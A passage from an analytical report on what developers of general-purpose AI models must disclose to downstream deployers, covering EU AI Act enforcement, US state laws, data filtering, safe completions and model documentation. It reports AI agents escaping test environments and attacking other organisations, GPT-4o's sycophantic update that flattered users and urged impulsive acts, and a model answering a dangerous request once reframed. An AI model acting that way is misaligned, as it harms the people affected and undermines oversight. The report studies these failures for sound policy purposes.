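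The program that writes the patient letters may never come under those rules. AI in a regulated product can become high-risk by serving as a safety component, but the new law narrows that term to exclude systems meant solely to assist users or make a service more efficient. A software firm would probably describe a letter-writing program that way. Unless the program counted as a medical device in its own right, the firm might not have to give the hospital the detailed instructions that accompany a high-risk system.

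### When a customer becomes a developer

After a software firm fine-tunes a model, the developer's documentation may no longer describe it accurately. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission chose not to treat every such firm as a developer under the Act. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that modify a model become providers of it only in exceptional cases.

A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for systemic risk, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly four days to do that much. A small firm that ran one such chip for a week would use less than a five-thousandth of that amount.

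Customers often don't know how much computation was used to train the original model, and Annex XII does not oblige developers to tell them. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. When it issued the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold. A company whose modification reaches it has to document only that modification, as the Code's Transparency chapter confirms. The guidelines are not binding law, but in them the Commission explains how it will enforce the Act.

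The rule spares the three-person company that fine-tunes a model for legal advice from documenting a model it did not create. But it relies on computation, which is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. For example, fine-tuning language models to sound warmer also made them less reliable. A company could make the same change to its own product without becoming the provider of a new model. The original developer would have no duty to document the change, and neither would the company under Article 53. If the product were high-risk, the company would eventually have to test it under separate rules, but for other products the change could go unrecorded.

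Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market and another company builds the model into a product it sells there, that company counts as the model's provider. It then has to document a model it may know very little about.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers have had to comply with these rules since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the powers the Office gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a developer to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, independent experts could carry out evaluations for the Office, and measures could include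 withdrawing or recalling a model. The Act also covers American and Chinese developers, since it applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model developers in their dealings with the AI Office and 29 August was a Saturday.

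Some of the requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published adequate summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In October, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies among the recipients.

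The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, the recipient of a simple request need not answer it, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. However, Mondaq's commentary and the dpa report both describe the requests to developers of general-purpose models as binding, and the commentary says that ignoring one can bring the full fine.

The AI Office then turned to that summer's incidents, in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen said in Lisbon on 9 November that the Office had sent both companies further questions the previous Friday about how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's enquiries to October, so there may have been more than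 one round. In early December, unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the objection is that the Act applies to models on the market, not to those still in testing. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during tests, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Article 55 gives the Commission some support, since it requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use.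 The lawyers can answer that this duty applies only once a model is on the market. The outcome matters to deployers because the most serious faults may first appear in tests, before a developer owes its customers any documentation.

None of the requests reported so far concerns whether developers give downstream providers the information they are owed. Mätzler infers that the AI Office expects developers to have their documentation ready, but the office's known priorities are safety and copyright. For now, enforcement of the duty to inform probably depends on complaints from downstream providers.

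On 31 July 2026, the European Commission opened a complaints channel for downstream providers. According to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds on a model can report the model's developer for breaching Articles 53 to 55 of the EU AI Act. The company must show that it is a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and supply enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. It can write in any official EU language.

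The complaint can't be anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the accused developer can obtain access to the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps personal data from the complaint for ten years after closing the file. The software firm would be accusing, under its own name, a supplier that its product depends on and that may have few substitutes, so many firms will probably prefer to work around the fault. An employee might be able to use the separate whistleblower tool, which accepts anonymous reports, but it is meant for individuals, not companies with commercial grievances.

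A hospital that only uses the letter program can't use the downstream channel. It can't report breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the AI Office's general complaints tool either, because the tool excludes them. The hospital can complain to a national authority about the program, or ask the software firm to complain about the model.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to follow up many complaints. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported in 2026 that only 40 people there worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, the AI Office has good reason to start with agents that hack other companies, so a complaint about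 a missing error rate for Somali may wait a long time.

### California, New York and the G7

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 53. The closest equivalents are state laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. By the time it releases a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report that lists the languages the model supports, its output formats, its intended uses and any general restrictions on those uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must separately publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks.

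Deployers are better off than in Europe in one respect, because anyone can read all this and a hospital doesn't have to go through its software supplier. But the report is not written for deployers. A hospital could learn from it whether the model supports Somali, though the developer doesn't have to say how well. The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come through certain routes, such as help with weapons, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control, so a translation fault that harmed patients in forty hospitals would not qualify.

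SB 53 gives deployers no right to ask the developer for more information or to run tests. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the developer's duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law handles secrecy better than the European rules, under which a software firm may not find out that something is missing. Under SB 53, a developer may remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret.

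New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's SB 53. The main differences are that developers must report serious safety incidents to the authorities within 72 hours, where California generally allows 15 days, and that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees developers. Like SB 53, the act serves regulators and the public, and deployers benefit only as members of the public.

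The G7's voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct, agreed in October 2023, comes closer to what deployers need. Its third action asks developers of advanced AI to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The reports should include the results of safety evaluations and any significant limits on performance that affect where a system is suitable. They should also be clear enough for deployers and users to interpret the system's output.

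On paper, this code offers a hospital more than any of the binding laws, since it names deployers as readers and calls for developers to describe the limits of a model's performance, whereas Annex XII requires a description of the model. But it leaves the level of detail to the developer. A statement that performance is lower in less common languages would arguably satisfy the code, yet the hospital would learn almost nothing from it about how well the model handles Somali. The code also gives deployers no right to test the model. Since 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has published developers' own accounts of how they apply the code, but a hospital that finds one of these accounts too vague has nobody to complain to.

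## Do safeguards built into the model hold in other people's products?

A hospital that has little right to information about a model and no right to test it depends heavily on the safeguards the developer has built in. Some are so deeply built into the model that a customer can hardly alter them, while others are lost if the customer leaves out one component.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

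Removing dangerous material from the training data is the safeguard that a customer is least likely to undo. If the data contain nothing about making a virus more dangerous, the model does not learn how to do it, and a software firm cannot accidentally restore that knowledge. But the dangerous documents are difficult to find among hundreds of millions of others.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data in two steps. First, a program searched every document for words from a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these words and stayed in the data without further checks. Second, a small language model trained to tell worrying texts from ordinary biology classified the rest. Because the word search takes little computation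 and left only about 8% of the documents for the second step, the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and removed everything the word search had caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training data. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered and some on unfiltered data. The test questions covered biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

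The filter's protection also lasted when the researchers trained the models further. Unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, and even text on the missing subject restored little of it over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards the researchers had added after training. The firm behind the patient letters could probably fine-tune such a model on Somali medical texts without weakening this protection.

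Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored every document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons fell modestly, from 33.7% to 30.8%. They report a 33% reduction in harmful capability because guessing would give 25%, so the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Unlike O'Brien and colleagues, they did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge. They also do not give the share of the data they removed.

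Their study is more informative about what a model loses to filtering. When they set the threshold too strictly, the main loss was ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, none of the useful abilities they measured dropped significantly. It was also hard to predict which filter would work. The one that did best on artificial test documents took too much computing to run on everything, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a less demanding filter had flagged. The resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than a model trained with no filter.

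A hospital has reason to care about this loss, since a paper on treating an infection could easily contain two words from a list about biological threats. Filters that remove individual tokens instead of whole documents might reduce the loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that such filters work at scale even when the labels marking dangerous text are imperfect.

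Better filtering of training data would not stop a model from using information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. The filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when given the relevant passage, so the safeguard is weaker in a product that searches the web. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person with the same search tool could find the passage without the model. They also think developers that keep their weights private could benefit from a model's ability to use information it is given. Such a developer could store sensitive knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users, much as it might offer them a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

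The other limit is that filtering seems to work for facts but not for habits such as rudeness. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas rude text is almost everywhere. Other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to such behaviour to learn to avoid it. Filtering also wouldn't help with the Somali letters, where the likely problem is too little text.

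A customer may not know whether its model has been through such a filter. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about their training data. OpenAI does report filtering hazardous biological knowledge out of the data for an open-weight model. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. He thinks it is not enough by itself for open models, and expects it to become less effective as models improve.

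### Refusals and safe completions

Most safeguards come later, when the developer trains the model to respond well to people. Traditionally, developers reward the model for answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones, which makes its response depend on how the request sounds. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way. The model fully answered a question about setting off a firework charge from a distance when it was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

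Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained GPT-5 with a method that judges the answer instead of the request. During training, each answer to a sensitive request receives a score between 0 and 1 for helpfulness (h) and another for safety (s). The reward is the product of the two:

r = h × s

Suppose someone asks a dangerous question. A complete answer might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles, leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a legal alternative might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.6. Training therefore steers the model towards this last kind of answer, which OpenAI calls a safe completion. The model still refuses when no part of a request is safe to fulfil, but it learns to give a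 reason and suggest something else.

In the most controlled comparison, the researchers trained two models that were identical except that one used safe-completion training and the other refusal training, then gave both about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could have good or bad purposes. The two were about equally safe on plainly malicious requests, although the safe-completion model did slightly worse on those about illegal activity. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's rules, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%.

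Its mistakes were also milder. The difference was largest between GPT-5 and o3 on 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of the answers that broke the safety rules, 14.7% of GPT-5's could have done moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the new training.

OpenAI ran these tests on its own models with prompts from its own chatbot. The tests don't show how well either method works when another company writes the model's instructions. Both methods have the advantage of training the behaviour into the weights, so it reaches every product built on the model without any effort by the product's developer. However, later fine-tuning can weaken trained refusals.

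Safe completion helps most when the danger lies in the details of the answer, as with weapons. It does little against Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a phishing email, because the email's text is harmless in itself.

Some honest users also get less useful answers. When Yuan and colleagues put the firework question to GPT-5, it gave no figures and referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. A licensed professional might find that mildly annoying, but a program built to receive a number may break when it gets three paragraphs of advice. Software firms therefore have good reason to test how their products handle partial answers. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more conservative change, which does not alter which requests a model refuses but steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

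### Rewarding a model for admitting that it does not know

None of this stops a model from making unintentional mistakes. The software firm's worst case is a letter in fluent Somali that gives the wrong dose, and it would much prefer a letter with a gap in it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual tests of AI models encourage fluent mistakes like this.

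Some errors are hard to avoid in the first stage of training, because many facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead. But developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

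When a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, guessing always raises a model's expected score, because even a wild guess at a birthday might be right. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave some, but perhaps less than for a passable answer containing invented facts.

Their solution is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. Each question sets a confidence threshold, t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. On average, a guess now earns

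p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.9, a mistake costs nine points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose three points on average by answering, so it does better to admit that it doesn't know. With a 95% chance, it would gain half a point and should answer. Kalai and colleagues want to put this rule into the established benchmarks. Separate tests for invented facts already exist, but a developer has little reason to do well on them if honesty costs it points everywhere else.

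This could be an unusually good safeguard for products that other companies build, because those companies can set the threshold in their instructions. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does, which the software firm knows better than the developer. The firm could require near-certainty for doses and much less for the wording of a greeting. The developer would only have to train the model to apply whatever threshold it receives.

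Kalai and colleagues support their case with proofs and a count of benchmarks, but leave open whether existing models can adjust their answers in this way. A model might also say "I don't know" often but at the wrong moments. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on open models, takes its title from this distinction. The problem would be a particular danger in Somali, since a model trained on little text in a language may also be poor at judging its own mistakes in it. Even if the method works perfectly, a strict threshold could leave so many gaps in the letters that the doctor might as well write them herself.

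### What a customer may change

Developers leave some behaviour open so that customers can adapt the model to their products. OpenAI sets out what it leaves open in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to follow instructions from users and from companies that build on it, unless those instructions fall into specific categories that call for refusal or safe completion. OpenAI's own rules take priority, followed by the instructions of the company that built the product, then those of the user.

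OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which customers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. The model changes some defaults only when explicitly instructed, but can adjust others to suit the context.

| Behaviour | Can the software firm change it? |
|---|---|
| Refusing to contribute to catastrophes, direct physical harm or breaches of the law | No |
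| Extra protection for users under 18 | No |
| Truthfulness and objectivity | Yes, by explicit instruction |
| Tone and style | Yes, and the model may also infer them from context |

A customer can switch off truthfulness, as a game company may want to do for a character who lies. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction so that the change remains visible. It is visible to whoever writes the instruction, but in the hospital that is the software firm, and the patient never sees it. OpenAI also promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but this promise does not cover products that other companies build.

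OpenAI sets few hard rules because it wants to leave customers as much freedom as it safely can, so the rules cover little of what worries a hospital, such as mistranslation. A model can follow a rule against helping to make weapons, but not a rule against errors it does not detect.

OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training may lag behind the document or accidentally teach something else, and it cannot cover every situation. To measure the gap, OpenAI published a test with 596 prompts for 225 points in the Spec, an average of fewer than three per point. The prompts are short conversations, but a real product may surround each request with pages of instructions and documents, so the test is weak evidence of whether the defaults hold there.

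### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, when the company updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

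The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for the kinds of answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The new version generally scored well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released it on the basis of the good results, despite the experts' unease.

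By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Both sides of the argument about developers' duties could cite this episode. One company's mistake, which its own tests missed, reached an enormous number of people within two days. But the company could withdraw the faulty version for everyone within a few more days.

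A firm that builds on someone else's model could not count on such a quick repair. OpenAI first changed the instructions it writes for ChatGPT, which does nothing for a product that has its own instructions. The firm may also hear about the problem late. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it admits that its release notes contained too little information.

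OpenAI has since promised to treat faults such as sycophancy and invented facts as reasons to stop a release, even when other results look good. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. The second promise may be more useful to a software firm, which could then test the new version on old case notes before any patient receives a letter it produced.

### Filters around the model

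A developer can also add filters that run separately from the model. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each answer before it reaches the user. The developer can improve a filter without retraining the model, and fine-tuning the model does not alter the filter. O'Brien and colleagues think that input filters can greatly reduce how often attempts to trick a model succeed, though some will still get through.

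A filter works only on traffic that passes through it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same research, notes that refusals and input filters can plausibly work only where people reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Anyone who downloads an open model decides whether to run a filter with it.

Customers have good reasons to want control over filters. A filter designed for a general chatbot might block any mention of overdoses, sexual health or suicide, but a hospital has to write to patients about all three. If the filter wrongly blocked one harmless letter in 200, a hospital that sends 1,000 letters a day would lose five a day, probably letters to the patients who most need careful communication. If the software firm can adjust the filter, it can let these subjects through. It can also add checks that the developer is unlikely to think of. For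 example, comparing every number in a letter with the numbers in the doctor's notes might prevent more wrong doses than anything the developer could build into the model.

A firm that can adjust a filter may also be able to remove it, and may do so under pressure because filters cost money and slow the product down. How much harm this does depends on the kind of danger. A firm that omits a check on drug doses harms only its own patients. But if one firm omits the filter against weapons, anyone looking for that kind of help can use its product, and the filters in a thousand other products offer little protection. It therefore makes sense for developers to let customers adjust most filters but to keep those against the most severe misuse on their own servers, where customers can't switch them off.

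## Does documentation by capability category tell deployers what they need?

The software firm behind the patient letters can add checks only where it expects the model to fail. It will compare the doses, because a wrong dose is clearly dangerous, but it will not think to check whether the model confuses "twice a day" with "every two days" in Somali unless someone has warned it. The developer's documentation is the obvious place for such a warning, especially if it reports the model's results separately for each class of task. Developers publish many scores, but customers can seldom apply them to their own products.

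### Model cards and models without a fixed use

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document in which developers state what a model is for and report its test results separately for different groups of people. This matters because an overall figure can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a face recognition program makes mistakes with 2% of the men and 10% of the women in a test, and a quarter of the people tested are women. The overall error rate is 4%. A customer whose users are mostly women would greatly underestimate how often the program fails them if it saw only that number.

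A developer can fill in such a card for a model with one task, but a general-purpose model would need many more results. Testing 20 types of task in 50 languages for ten groups of users would produce 10,000 separate results. At 200 test questions each, someone would have to mark two million answers, and many of the markers would need both a rare language and professional knowledge. Even then, a measured error rate of 10% in each result would be uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

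Developers therefore have to choose what to test and report, and they have commercial reasons to choose flattering results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that good capability scores help a company sell its model, whereas publishing risks could expose it to lawsuits from customers.

The statement of intended use is also harder to write for a general-purpose model. The maker of a face recognition program can name its purpose and warn against other uses. The developer of a language model could write "text generation", but that describes every language model, so it doesn't help anyone choose one. Wan and colleagues no longer give companies credit for descriptions this broad. They want a list of the abilities the developer deliberately trained the model to have.

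### What the EU's form tells downstream providers

Developers that follow the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice can record the required information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Tick boxes beside each field show whether the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers may receive the answer. Developers should give downstream providers their part without being asked, while the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs.

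Most of the form for downstream providers follows the list in Annex XII. The developer must also name any earlier model from which it derived this one, which can help a firm look up the known faults of the original.

The answers in the documentation can be very short. The recommended length for the description of the model's architecture is 20 words, and downstream providers learn only a range for the model's size, such as 100 to 500 billion parameters.

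Another field lists any extra material the developer offers, such as its testing code. A software firm could use that code to repeat the developer's tests, but the developer has to list only what it has already decided to share.

The fields on use look more promising, but a developer could write "translation" in them without naming any languages. The developer must describe either the uses it intends or those it restricts, in a recommended 200 words, and the form lists translation as an example of an intended use.

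Developers tell downstream providers the type and origin of the training data and describe in general terms how they processed it. A provider might learn from this description whether the developer filtered out texts about biological threats.

None of these fields is for a test result, an error rate or a list of known weaknesses. A developer that keeps to the recommended lengths will write about 1,120 words of description in total for downstream providers. The column headings in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) show that other parts of the same form cover some of what these descriptions leave out.

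| Subject | What downstream providers receive | What only the authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Nothing | The main stages, the important decisions and the reasons for them |
| Content of the data | Media, broad sources and processing | Subjects, regions and languages, and the amount of data |
| Bias in the data | Nothing | Any methods the developer used to detect and address it |
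| Computation and energy | Nothing | The amounts used, and how the developer measured them |

For the patient letters, the most important omission is the description of languages and subjects. A firm that saw no Somali in the description would know to test that language first, although the description would not show how well the model writes Somali. The developer has to write this description anyway, and sharing a list of the main languages seems harmless. The European Commission encourages developers to consider publishing what they document, but leaves the choice to them.

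The form is short enough for a small developer to complete, and it leaves out test scores that customers might misread. A field for known weaknesses would not take much more work, though. A firm can use the Code's 14-day rule to request more information, but it has to suspect a weakness before it can ask about it.

### What separate scores would add

Suppose a developer did publish separate results. Its model, A, completes 95% of drafting tasks correctly, 80% of summaries and 60% of translations, an average of 78%. For the software firm, drafting makes up 20% of the work, summarising 30% and translation 50%. It should give each score the same weight as that task has in its own work:

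0.2 × 95 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 73%

In 1,000 tasks, the firm should expect about 270 failures, where the published average would have led it to expect about 217.

The difference matters more when the firm is choosing between models. Model B has the same average but is better at translation and worse at drafting. A second firm, which mainly does drafting, splits its work 70%, 20% and 10% across the same three tasks.

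| | Drafting | Summaries | Translation | Average | Expected by the firm that mainly translates | Expected by the company that mainly drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 60% | 78% | 73% | 88.5% |
| Model B | 80% | 80% | 75% | 78% | 77.5% | 79.5% |

The best argument for documentation by capability category is that separate scores let each company pick the model that suits it without running its own tests. A buyer who saw only average scores would think models with the same average were equally good.

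But the calculation works only if a company's tasks resemble those in the developer's test. Model A's 60% for translation might be an average of 90% for French and 30% for Somali. If the company translates only into Somali, its expected success rate drops from 73% to 58%. A developer can split its categories further, but it soon runs into the problem of the 10,000 results.

Many real tasks also fall into two categories at once. Suppose the model gets the medicine right in 90% of letters and the Somali right in 70%. If the two kinds of mistake occur independently, 63% of the letters will be free of both. The figure could be as high as 70% if the medical mistakes all occur in letters whose Somali is also wrong, or as low as 60% if no letter contains both kinds. All these estimates assume that medicine is no harder for the model in Somali than in English, which is doubtful because the model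 may know what a drug does but lack the Somali words to explain it.

A percentage also gives every mistake the same weight, so an awkward greeting and a tenfold overdose might each count as one failed letter. The firm needs to know what kinds of mistake the model makes as well as how many, so a few examples of typical failures could be more useful than a more precise percentage.

### Predicting success on a new task

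A capability profile is a more ambitious kind of documentation, meant to cover tasks the developer never tested. Testers rate how much of each ability a task requires, instead of sorting tasks into categories. A patient letter in Somali, for example, might require some medical knowledge, a good command of the language and hardly any arithmetic.

To make the profile, the testers define a scale for each ability, describe each level, and rate every question in a large collection on these scales. They then give the model the questions and see how quickly its success rate falls as the demands rise. The model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Anyone considering the model for a new task can rate that task on the same scales and compare its demands with the model's scores.

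The simplest formula for the comparison comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. If the model's ability is a and the task's demand is d, the probability of success is

P = 1/(1 + e^(d − a))

When ability and demand are equal, P is 50%. Suppose the model has level 5 in medical knowledge and level 3 in Somali, while the letter demands level 3 in medical knowledge and level 4 in Somali. The formula gives an 88% chance that the medical content will be correct but only a 27% chance that the Somali will be. If the two are independent, both will be correct in fewer than one letter in four. The firm would know before writing any software that it needed another model or a human translator.

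Such a profile could suit the way these models reach the market, because the developer would measure the model once and each customer would rate its own tasks in private. Unlike Brakel and Uuk's "know your customer" checks, this would not require customers to describe their products to the developer.

However, the prediction depends on the ratings, and a firm that has never built a medical product may misjudge how hard its letters are. A model can also fail for reasons that no scale covers, such as a badly scanned page of notes. The profile describes the model as the developer tested it, so the firm may get different results if it fine-tunes the model or gives it long instructions. A profile can help a firm reject an unsuitable model, but it cannot show that a finished product is safe.

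### How much developers disclose

Where the law lets developers choose what to disclose, what customers learn depends on each company's practices. Wan and colleagues measured these practices at 13 developers of foundation models, a common name for general-purpose models, using 100 criteria that a company either meets or does not. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computation, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use.

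Researchers invited 23 companies to take part, and seven submitted reports. For six others, the researchers compiled reports from public documents, using an AI agent to help them search. Two researchers scored every criterion independently and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers wrote 55 new criteria for 2025, left only nine unchanged, made several others stricter, and scored some companies for the first time. Part of the decline still came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed how much computation it used for training in 2024 but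 not in 2025.

The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Perhaps business customers ask harder questions than the public does, though Amazon, which the researchers also classed as selling mainly to businesses, scored only 39. IBM's score makes it hard to accept the argument, made by one company that refused to take part, that this kind of transparency is not appropriate for companies that serve businesses.

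Twelve of the 13 companies, all but Midjourney, published results from capability tests of their models, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Without the code and prompts, a customer cannot tell how much a score depends on how the developer ran the test. Wan and colleagues cite research showing that seemingly minor details of a test's setup can change results a great deal.

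None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the test questions. If a question was in the training data, the model may reproduce the answer without being able to solve similar problems. Suppose 30% of the questions in a test were in the training data, and the model answers 95% of those correctly but only 60% of the rest. The developer would report a score of 70.5%. The software firm's letters are not in the training data, so the firm should expect about 60%. Splitting the results by category doesn't solve this and could make it worse, since some categories may contain many more questions from the training data than others.

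The companies disclosed less about risks than about capabilities, meeting on average 32% of the criteria on risks and 40% of those on capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results at release. The index is less informative about ordinary weaknesses, because Wan and colleagues merged their separate criteria on limitations into those on risks. A company could score well on the merged criteria by reporting tests of whether its model helps with weapons, without mentioning the languages in which the model performs badly.

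The firm would not have learned much about languages from the companies' disclosures about training data either. Of the 13 companies, eight disclosed nothing about the properties of their data, and three disclosed only the amount. At most two, IBM and perhaps Writer, described the mix of languages.

Companies were more forthcoming with rules and advice for their customers. They met 69% of the criteria on acceptable use and 75% of those on protective measures in finished products, such as guidance on responsible use. They met only 25% of the criteria on how much people use the models and for what, and 29% of those on the models' customers and impact. A hospital, for example, could easily find out which uses of a model were prohibited, but not how the model had worked in other hospitals.

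All 13 companies published a record of changes to their models, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, did not explain how they number and retire versions. A firm may then struggle to tell whether it is using the version the developer tested. The developer may also serve customers a compressed version because it is cheaper to run, and compression can affect the quality of the answers.

These results cover each company's flagship model in May 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. They measure only whether a company discloses information, not whether that information is favorable. A developer could meet every criterion with a model that writes Somali badly, but a deployer would at least have a fair chance of learning this from the disclosures.

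### A bank and its recruitment system

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what a company needs to know about someone else's model. It describes a system for sorting job applications. The research group includes academics from three institutions in Pisa and staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, whose software and compliance teams helped design the study.

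The system first extracts information from CVs and job descriptions. It turns this information into lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores how well each applicant fits the job, and ranks the applicants to make a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The bank would use another company's language model at several of these stages without training it further.

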